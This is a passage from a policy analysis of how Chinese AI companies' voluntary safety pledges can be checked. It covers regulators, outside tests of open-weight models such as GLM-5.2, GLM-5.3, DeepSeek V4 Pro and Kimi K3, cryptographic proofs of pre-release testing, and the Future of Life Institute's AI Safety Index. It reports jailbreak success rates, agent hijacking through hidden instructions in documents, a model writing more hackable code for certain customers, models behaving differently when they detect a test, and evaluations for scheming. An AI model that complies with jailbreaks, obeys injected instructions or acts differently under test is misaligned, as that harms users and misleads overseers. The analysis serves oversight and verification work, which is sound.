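CAICT published the July 2025 framework in Chinese and English. The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as a key to gaining "society's trust" (社会信任), which the English version renders as "the trust of the international community". The English text of December 2024 has a similar phrase, "the trust of the global community". In the seventh point, companies promise to help close the "intelligence divide" in the Chinese version and the "global intelligence divide" in the English version.

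*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China in international discussions. The translators therefore probably wrote the English version for foreign readers. The seven promises are nearly identical in the two versions, so it would be unfair to accuse CnAISDA of telling each audience something different.

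A few differences between the Chinese and English versions affect how a checker would score the promises. In the Chinese version, companies promise to red-team models (红队测试) before release, while the English wording is "rigorously test". On training data, the Chinese verb (把控) means roughly to keep control of accuracy and reliability, while the English "ensuring" is a stronger promise, so a company with a sensible process and some bad data could keep the Chinese promise and break the English one. Neither version includes a rule on which text prevails. Since this is a domestic pledge by Chinese companies, it makes sense to base the indicators on the Chinese text and note where the English would change the result.

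### Three commitments as questions

The table breaks the first, fourth and sixth commitments into indicators, in the same way as the White House commitments, and applies them to two signatories. It leaves out the parts of the sixth that concern research. The evidence on Tencent comes from CAICT's study. The evidence on Z.ai comes from its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when the company held back the weights because of cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. "Not shown" means this evidence does not answer the question, though the company may have published an answer elsewhere.

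| Question | Tencent | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| **I. Risk management** | | |
| Has it designated a leader for AI safety? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Does it have a dedicated safety team or body? | Yes | Not shown |
| Has it set a risk baseline? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Does it take precautions when it opens a model's weights? | Not shown | Yes |
| **IV. Infrastructure** | | |
| Does it monitor the systems its AI runs on? | Yes | Not shown |
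| Does it run regular penetration tests? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Does it have an incident plan that assigns responsibilities? | Not shown | Not shown |
| **VI. Misuse** | | |
| Has it assessed misuse in a high-risk field? | Not shown | Yes |
| Has it acted to prevent that misuse? | Not shown | Partly |

Tencent gets its first yes because CAICT reports that it has set up an organisation to govern AI safety. It gets its second, for infrastructure, because one of its security laboratories built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for known weaknesses, and the company also tracks new vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that Tencent tests its systems regularly, so the next question, about regular testing, stays open. The speech-recognition company iFlytek would come closer to a yes on that question, because CAICT describes penetration tests of its training platform and user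 interfaces but doesn't say how often iFlytek runs them.

Z.ai's delay counts as a precaution, and its reason for delaying shows that it had considered how attackers might use the model. But Z.ai gets only a "partly" rating for preventing misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify the model once the weights were public. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source software for bugs, which would help defenders but would not restrain attackers.

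Most of the answers are "not shown", partly because CAICT chose its examples to illustrate advice, not to audit anyone. Another reason is that the pledge commits companies to set a baseline but not to disclose it, so even a thorough search might not show whether a company has set one.

Z.ai has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay was meant to keep its Seoul pause pledge or was a separate decision about one model.

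### The dispute over compliance

In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, October 2025), Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of China's domestic commitments. A reader called the article highly misleading. The reader said the second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it, and that DeepSeek and other companies had already disclosed in July how they were carrying out the original commitments.

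The reader's reply does not answer the claim about Seoul. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and disclosures under the AIIA's text cannot replace the safety framework that Seoul signatories promised. None of the three Chinese signatories appears on METR's 2025 lists of published frameworks. For MiniMax and 01.AI, this absence is close to proof of a broken promise, although both joined only in the month of the deadline.

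Zhipu's case is less clear, because the Future of Life Institute recorded its framework as published in November 2025. The following July, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing and updating fuller frameworks, but no Chinese company. This does not prove that Zhipu has no framework, but its compliance remains unproven until somebody can point to the document.

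The July text of the domestic pledges is a set of commitments, not a work plan, but CAICT announced alongside it that it would work with the signatories on disclosures and on testing to put the framework into practice. More importantly, the framework's preamble names CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions and universities, as the ones launching it. CAICT's announcement includes no list of companies.

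A website that CAICT and the AIIA launched that month lists the original 17 companies, including DeepSeek, plus Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. Concordia AI presents these 22 as signatories of the updated commitments, but according to CAICT's study, they signed the December 2024 text. CAICT drafted that text and helps run the list, so its account should carry more weight. DeepSeek had not withdrawn, and it is probably missing from a second round of signing only because there wasn't one.

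The AIIA released the companies' disclosures on 18 July 2025. CAICT and the law firm summary in Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) both give figures of 22 signatories, 18 of which had disclosed what they were doing, and 43 examples of practice. Neither account lists all 18 companies. Bird & Bird names Alibaba and Baidu, so the reader's statement that DeepSeek was among the 18 needs checking against the AIIA's website.

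The release came eight days before the new framework, so it covers only the original six commitments, not the new promises on misuse and international cooperation.

### What the disclosures contain

The 43 examples cover a range of practices, including how companies organise their safety teams, set risk baselines, red-team models and respond to emergencies. CAICT had been collecting them since March. Concordia AI describes the entries as brief, relatively generic summaries of common practices, with little detail about any individual company.

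Simple arithmetic supports that description. A complete set of disclosures would show what each of the 18 companies had done about each of the six commitments, which makes at least 108 items. If each of the 43 examples described one company's work on one commitment, they would cover at most 40% of those items. An example could describe several companies at once, which would raise the coverage but make it harder to hold any one company to the description.

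A disclosure counts towards the fifth commitment, in which companies promise to disclose their safety measures. For the other commitments, a disclosure is only the company's own account, and CAICT does not claim otherwise. Its January 2026 study treats testing as a future step that could confirm that the disclosures are true and that the practices work. Six months after the companies published their disclosures, CAICT, which had collected them, had not yet reported checking them.

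### Developments in 2026

CAICT invited companies to register their models for a new round of safety tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). These tests could provide evidence about how a product behaves, but they would not show whether the company designated a safety leader or tested its last update before release. Most of the results CAICT reported from its 2025 tests are anonymous, so readers cannot match them to a company's pledge.

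No second round of disclosures seems to have appeared, and CAICT's latest count of signatories is still 22. Some sources give an older number. China Daily notes that the International AI Safety Report 2026 refers to 17 companies. The 2025 framework no longer mentions the safety of AI agents, but work on it continues elsewhere. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, listed agent safety among its priorities for 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

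Some Chinese companies have acted on their own. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department and that the start-up Moonshot AI was restricting the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. ByteDance's department is relevant to the AIIA's first commitment, which the company signed through Volcano Engine. Moonshot is not among the 22 signatories, so its restrictions do not fulfil an AIIA pledge. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which Chinese companies are taking precautions.

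### CAICT's many roles

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the AIIA. CAICT drafted the 2024 commitments, led the launch of the 2025 framework, and collects the companies' disclosures. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the AIIA's secretary-general. CAICT also tests models, issues certificates, and leads work on an industry standard for managing AI risks. One of its experts, Wei Kai, is a vice-chair of a working group at TC260.

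CAICT knows the companies and has technical staff, and a request from a ministry's institute is harder to ignore than an email from a foreign nonprofit. These advantages may be one reason why 18 of the 22 companies supplied something within months. Nobody had a role comparable to CAICT's for the White House or Seoul commitments.

But CAICT is checking a programme that it created. If it announced that half the signatories had broken their promises, it would embarrass itself, its ministry and companies whose cooperation it needs for other work. In its January study, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their guidance and support. This doesn't show that CAICT has hidden a failure, but it does mean that CAICT would need to publish evidence to support any statement that a company had kept its pledge.

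CnAISDA cannot provide an independent check. CAICT is one of its members, along with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. Several members test models, but CnAISDA itself does not, and in October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own. An official from China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government supports it, though Singer and colleagues found its exact relationship with the state unclear.

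Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that Chinese bodies with the authority to regulate AI often lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models, while those that can evaluate them often lack regulatory authority.

### Laws that do the work of pledges

Chinese law already requires some of what companies elsewhere have only promised. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, it must complete a safety assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By the end of June 2025, companies had filed 439 services and registered another 233 applications that used models already on file.

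| Subject | Chinese rule or standard | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Safety assessment and filing | That the service has filed, but not the assessment |
| Marking AI content | Visible and hidden labels | The visible labels |
| Internal oversight | Ethics committees that review projects | Only what the company chooses to publish |
| Incidents | A standard with three incident types and four severity levels | Cases that regulators choose to publicise |

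The ethics committees are the newest of these. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies finalised measures requiring companies, universities and research institutes to set them up, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). CAICT may also run a centre that provides ethics reviews, which would add to its roles.

Regulators do enforce some of these rules. In the second quarter of 2025, the internet regulator in Guangdong province had an AI app removed from app stores because it had generated vulgar content and its operator had no adequate review process, security management system or emergency plan. The AIIA's fourth commitment also calls for emergency procedures, so the regulator punished a failure that the pledge could only discourage. But the published summary identifies the product only as "a certain AI app", so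 a checker cannot connect the penalty to a company or tell whether that company had signed any commitments.

Filing has the same problem, because the regulator receives the company's safety assessment but the public learns only that the service is on file. An outsider learns more from this than from the company's word alone, since the regulator has at least had the chance to object. But the public can't see what the company tested or how well the model did.

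Chinese authorities can publish information about companies' systems when they want to. In August 2025, Beijing's internet regulator released summaries of how six large online platforms' recommendation algorithms work. It could also release summaries of safety assessments, leaving out details that would help attackers.

Voluntary pledges in China can also shape later laws. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that, according to Singer, formed the basis for later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The current commitments could follow a similar path. Experts were circulating draft AI laws in October 2026, and TC260 had published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework a few weeks before. Companies that expect a pledge to become binding have a reason to take it seriously even if nobody is checking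 compliance yet.

### Does obeying the law keep a pledge?

Suppose a Chinese company has promised to be open about its use of AI, and it labels its AI-generated images because the law requires it to. Anyone checking whether it kept the promise has to decide whether the labels count as evidence.

The case for counting legal compliance as keeping a pledge is that a pledge concerns what the company does, whatever its motive. A user who sees the label gets the same benefit either way, and a company that could lose access to app stores is probably more reliable than one that has only made a promise. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues, so it would be odd to mark a company down because regulation had arrived. Refusing to count compliance would also make Chinese companies look worse than American ones for doing the same thing under stricter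 rules.

However, the law and the pledges often cover different risks. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". The second AIIA commitment requires red-teaming before every release and update, so a company could break this commitment while still satisfying the regulator.

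A related gap is that the incident standard does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The standard covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and one of its examples is an AI system that shares hacking techniques. But a company could follow it fully and still have no plan for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

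Legal compliance also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. Regulators often hold the evidence of compliance, and outsiders can't repeat their checks. Still, if a regulator has examined an assessment and approved the service, its approval is some evidence of compliance, and the company doesn't fully control it.

Legal compliance should count toward each clause of a voluntary commitment when the law requires exactly what that clause promises and there is evidence that the company did it. Visible labels meet this test easily because anyone can look for them. A filing is weak evidence that a company kept its promise to test models, because it shows that some assessment took place but not that anyone deliberately attacked the model. It is no evidence that the company set a Seoul threshold, since a company can file a service without deciding what level of catastrophic risk would make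 it stop.

A checker should also record which of the promises a company kept were already required by law. This applies to American companies too, now that California can fine a developer for ignoring its own safety framework. Otherwise, anyone comparing the two countries would credit companies for doing what their governments required.

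## Testing Chinese models without relying on the company's word

The public can't read the safety assessments that Chinese companies file with their regulator, but it can often test the companies' models. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have all released leading models with open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test one without the company's permission. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that such models are already widely used across the American economy, which gives outsiders a reason to test them.

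### What the weights can show about a pledge

A company can change a hosted model at any time, but it can't alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts this stability among the benefits of open weights. Two evaluators who disagree can retest the same file months later, and the company can't give a known tester special treatment.

This helps with only some of the promises in the Chinese commitments:

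| Promise | What a test of the weights can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release or update | How the released model behaves | Whether the company tested it, or what it did about the results |
| Disclose abilities, limits and risks | Whether published scores hold up | What the company knew and left out |
| Take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source models | How easily users can get round the model's refusals | How well the company protects its own service |
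| Protect users' data | Nothing | How the company stores it |

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows why a company's own service and downloaded copies of its model need separate tests. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the effects of training are in the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

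For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's hosted service might give different results, especially on safeguards. An outsider with an ordinary account can test that service too, but Z.ai could change it the next day.

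Outsiders will find it harder to establish whether the company tested the model before release. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, saying it needed the time to test and strengthen its controls. If outsiders find the safeguards weak, Z.ai may have skipped the tests, run poor ones, or seen the problem and released the model anyway.

An outside test occasionally gives a clue about a company's own testing. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill got round DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time, in areas including biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, was developed for the previous model and worked unchanged on V4 Pro. DeepSeek has promised to red-team every release. A competent red team would probably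 start with attacks that worked on the previous model, so if this one was public before the launch, DeepSeek either missed it or launched anyway. This is evidence of poor testing or a poor decision, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek did no testing.

### Checking the companies' own figures

In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

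This doesn't mean that DeepSeek invented its numbers. CAISI reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The disagreement comes mainly from the choice of tests:

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
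| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek did much worse on the two tests with non-public questions. Private tests are harder to game because developers can't easily train a model on questions they have never seen, though the gap may also reflect differences in the skills tested. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that favored American models after seeing the results, but it still decided which tests to include. A company can therefore report every score accurately and still mislead people about what its model can do.

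Z.ai had a similar problem with GLM-5.2. It rated the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai also reported no benchmark results for hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent. These omissions matter more than the optimistic coding claim because Z.ai has promised to disclose its models' risks.

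### Two evaluators, one model

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored companies' safety frameworks. But CAISI found that the model refused most malicious hacking requests.

CAISI's own results suggest an explanation. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. In ten other tasks, CAISI gave no openly malicious purpose and asked for exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.2 refused none of these. If SaferAI's tasks also left the purpose unstated, the two sets of hacking results are consistent, and GLM-5.2's refusals depended more on the stated purpose than on the task itself.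 Criminals have no reason to state their purpose, so the exploit tasks are the better test of a promise to prevent misuse.

CAISI's and SaferAI's biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones, so it must have refused some. SaferAI's "dual-use" tasks may have looked more innocent than CAISI's questions, since the term covers work with legitimate uses.

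Small samples add uncertainty. Even if a model refused all 30 of CAISI's hacking requests, it might still comply with almost 10% of similar ones.

Evaluators broadly agree about GLM-5.3's abilities:

- CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, note.
- The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
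- Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These evaluators used different tests and have different interests, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence. The evidence on safeguards is more one-sided. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own, more restricted releases are safer. The result is plausible, but an evaluator with no commercial interest in it should repeat the tests.

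In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left on the filters that American developers put around their public models. It added none to the Chinese models, because someone hosting a downloaded copy would have none by default. The comparison therefore shows what each kind of user would encounter, but not which company protects its own service better.

### How prompts and settings change a score

Prompt wording can affect scores even on a mathematics test. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% higher when CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for formatting answers. The choice of prompt is defensible as long as the evaluator discloses it.

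Other differences are harder to notice. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code when told that the customer was an American defence contractor. A standard coding test that never mentions a customer would miss this. The result doesn't show that Alibaba intended it, since a model can pick up such a pattern from its training data. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Any model may behave in ways that these evaluations miss, but open weights at least let outsiders keep trying new prompts.

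Scores can also change when the evaluator and the test stay the same. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its July assessment, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24%. Neither document explains the difference, which is more than twice the standard error. A gap of two or three points is therefore not enough to base a verdict on.

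Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on that test, a clearer lead over GLM-5.2. The British and American testers also had it attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. On average it reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no active defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work.

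The two institutes published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Even limited testing before the release is valuable, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But it doesn't show whether Moonshot ran any tests of its own.

### What Chinese evaluators measure

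The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have tested Chinese and foreign models against the red lines in their joint framework. AI Frontiers describes this as a significant step for China, where evaluators had previously paid little attention to dangers such as strategic deception by AI.

The July 2025 evaluation covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, and self-replication. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow is an early warning and red is an intolerable risk. No model reached a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so these results are weak evidence about GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

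Concordia AI launched a public risk monitoring platform in November 2025. It scores Chinese, American and European models on their dangerous abilities and their safeguards, and combines the two scores into a risk index. Anyone using such an index for open-weight models should look at the ability score separately, because users can remove the safeguards.

The state institute CAICT has run an AI safety benchmark since 2024. Most of the results are anonymous, so even someone with the weights of every Chinese model could not check them.

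"Safety" can also mean something different in Chinese testing. In 2024, the standards committee TC260 issued technical requirements for generative AI services that list 31 content risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Services must refuse at least 95% of a test bank of questions they should not answer. A model that refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown would do well on such a test without being any less likely to help someone build a weapon.

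American testing has also included political content. In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. This could matter a great deal to a newspaper or a school, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek kept a promise to prevent cyberattacks. In either country, an overall "safety" score that includes political answers needs to be separated into its parts before anyone uses it to check a pledge.

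National loyalty doesn't explain every result. *A Safety Report* (2026), a study by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and other institutions in China, Australia and the United States, gave its highest average scores on standard text safety tests to two American models, GPT-5.2 (91.59%) and Gemini 3 Pro (88.06%).

### Who tests, and who can repeat the tests

| Evaluator | Interest | Can others repeat the tests? |
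|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Part of the US government, with a role in promoting American AI | Yes for public benchmarks; no for its private tests, including those of safeguards |
| Anthropic | Sells competing models | The weights are public, but a repeat needs the same attacks |
| Irregular | Sells AI security work | Same |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed; builds its own models | Partly: the testing software is public |
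| Concordia AI | A Beijing consultancy that needs good relations with Chinese developers | Partly, where it uses public benchmarks |
| CAICT | Drafted the pledges and works with the signatories | No, while results are anonymous |

CAISI is unusually explicit about its interest in the results. In its account of its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, it describes itself as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The evaluation found DeepSeek's agents 12 times more likely than American ones to be hijacked. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", GovCon Exec reported. The finding can be politically useful to the government and still be true. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies, such as its finding that none of the 31 public attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2.

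Repeating a test is a better way to address concerns about bias than guessing at the tester's motives. Any capable laboratory, including one in Beijing, can download GLM-5.2 and run ExploitBench. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory even use the same British testing software, Inspect. But the hijacking and safeguard tests, which bear most directly on the pledges, are private. CAISI has a good reason to keep them private, since developers could train their models to pass published questions and criminals could learn from published attacks. Still, this means a Chinese company accused of weak safeguards has to rely on an American agency's account of the details.

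As one compromise, CAISI could share its private tests with an evaluator that both sides accept, and publish old questions when it replaces them.

### Dong Ting's case for proof

Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks verification should come before trust. Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing can't separate American evaluations from the interests of American companies, that a Chinese pledge without external verification does little to reassure Washington, and that each side's suspicion reinforces the other's.

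Dong points out that the Cold War superpowers managed arms control without trusting each other, by using satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections. For AI, Dong proposes replicable third-party tests before release, followed by tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography would let a company prove some of these facts to outsiders without revealing its weights or data.

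Dong concedes that the benchmarks, tools and rules are far from settled. Governments would still argue about where to set red lines and where test data should come from, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Dong therefore wants continuous checks instead of a one-off certificate.

The argument is strongest for closed models and for promises about process. Anyone can already download and test open-weight Chinese models, but Chinese evaluators can't download Claude or GPT, so a system based only on open weights would expose Chinese companies to far more scrutiny than American ones. However, Dong's examples of safety language used as industrial policy are all American, and a Chinese institute that publishes anonymous results gives outsiders just as little to verify.

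### What a cryptographic proof could show

Suppose a company wants to prove that its model passed a safety test before release, without giving anyone the weights:

1. The company computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if any number in the file changes. It publishes the fingerprint with a date.
2. An outside evaluator chooses the questions and publishes a fingerprint of them too, so that nobody can swap them later.
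3. The evaluator also fixes the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. Otherwise the company could run the test a hundred times and submit the best run.
4. The company runs the test and produces the answers, along with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data showing that the fingerprinted model gave these answers to these questions, without revealing the weights.
5. Anyone with the proof and the fingerprints can check it with a program. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

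If the evaluator publishes the proof before launch, outsiders know that the test took place in time, which they can't learn by testing the released model. They still have to establish that the company released the model that was tested. With open weights, they can compare the download's fingerprint with the tested model's. With a closed model, the company would have to keep supplying proofs for the answers its service gives.

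Even if the proof is valid, the questions might be too easy, or the model might have recognised the test and behaved unusually well. The proof also wouldn't show that the service's filters were switched on. As with any test before release, the company could still ignore the results or keep a riskier model for internal use.

Some parts of this scheme are much more mature than others. Fingerprints are easy to compute, and software distributors have used them for decades. An open-weight developer could give an evaluator a copy before release, and the evaluator could publish the fingerprint in its report. Z.ai could have done this during its two-week delay. Any last-minute fix would change the fingerprint, so the evaluator would have to repeat at least some tests.

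Zero-knowledge proofs for large language models are much less mature. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. An ExploitBench evaluation allows up to 300 messages on each of 41 tasks. At 15 minutes per message, proving all 12,300 would take about 128 days on one machine, even for the smaller model. Many machines could share the work, and researchers have since built faster systems, but no frontier developer appears to have published such a proof for a safety test. Dong is right that the cryptography exists, but it isn't yet practical for checking a frontier model.

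Special hardware is a quicker alternative to zero-knowledge proofs because it adds much less computing work. Some of Nvidia's data-centre chips can run a model in a sealed environment and help produce a signed record of what ran there. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could be difficult between the United States and China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

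## Grading a company: how the AI Safety Index works

A legislator or customer who wants to compare AI developers is unlikely to read every safety framework and test every model, and a rating saves them some of that work. One of the best known is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since late 2024. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute's home page still listed it as the current edition at the start of December. A new one may be close, since the institute aims to publish two a year and last winter's came out in December.

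### From evidence to a grade

The institute chose companies mainly by their models' positions on Arena, a public leaderboard, as of 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten.

Each company faces the same 37 indicators, which the institute sorts into six domains:

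| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests of the flagship model for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The published framework, on the four dimensions that SaferAI uses |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
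| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, participation in voluntary schemes, positions on regulation |

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from what companies had published, but also from some news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

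Staff then arranged the evidence into about 85 pages of grading sheets for a volunteer panel of seven academics and nonprofit leaders. Each reviewer covered only the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. To choose a grade, a reviewer reads the evidence on all the domain's indicators and decides how much each should count. The indicators are not scored individually, whereas the scorers of the White House commitments had to answer yes or no to every indicator.

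A short scale helps the reviewers apply similar standards. In risk assessment, for example, a B means robust tests, limited outside review and well-controlled harms, while an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm. Each description combines several qualities, so a company with excellent tests but poorly controlled harms fits none of them, and the reviewer has to decide which quality matters more.

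The institute calculates the overall grade in four steps:

1. Convert each reviewer's letter into a number. A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.
2. Average the reviewers' numbers for each domain. Grades of B, C+, C and D, for instance, would give 2.08.
3. Average the six domain scores.
4. Convert the result back into a letter.

The domains count equally, so the four indicators on safety frameworks together count as much as the ten on information sharing. If a reviewer gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, each safety framework indicator would count two and a half times as much as each information sharing indicator.

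### The summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.08 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
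| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.10 (D) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 1.12 (D) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.98 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 1.17 (D) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 1.02 (D) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers' comments explain many of these grades. On risk assessment, two reviewers thought OpenAI had covered the widest range of dangers. Another praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. But no company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review, which would compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the AI's help. One reviewer said xAI's tests had "gaping holes", including no data on whether its model could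 speed up AI research.

The evidence sheet records no independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine companies, although METR had by then published reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports. The sheet covers one model per company, which for Anthropic is Claude Opus 4.7, and METR's reviews concerned earlier models and reports. Someone who relied only on the sheet could wrongly conclude that no outsider had ever checked Anthropic's reasoning.

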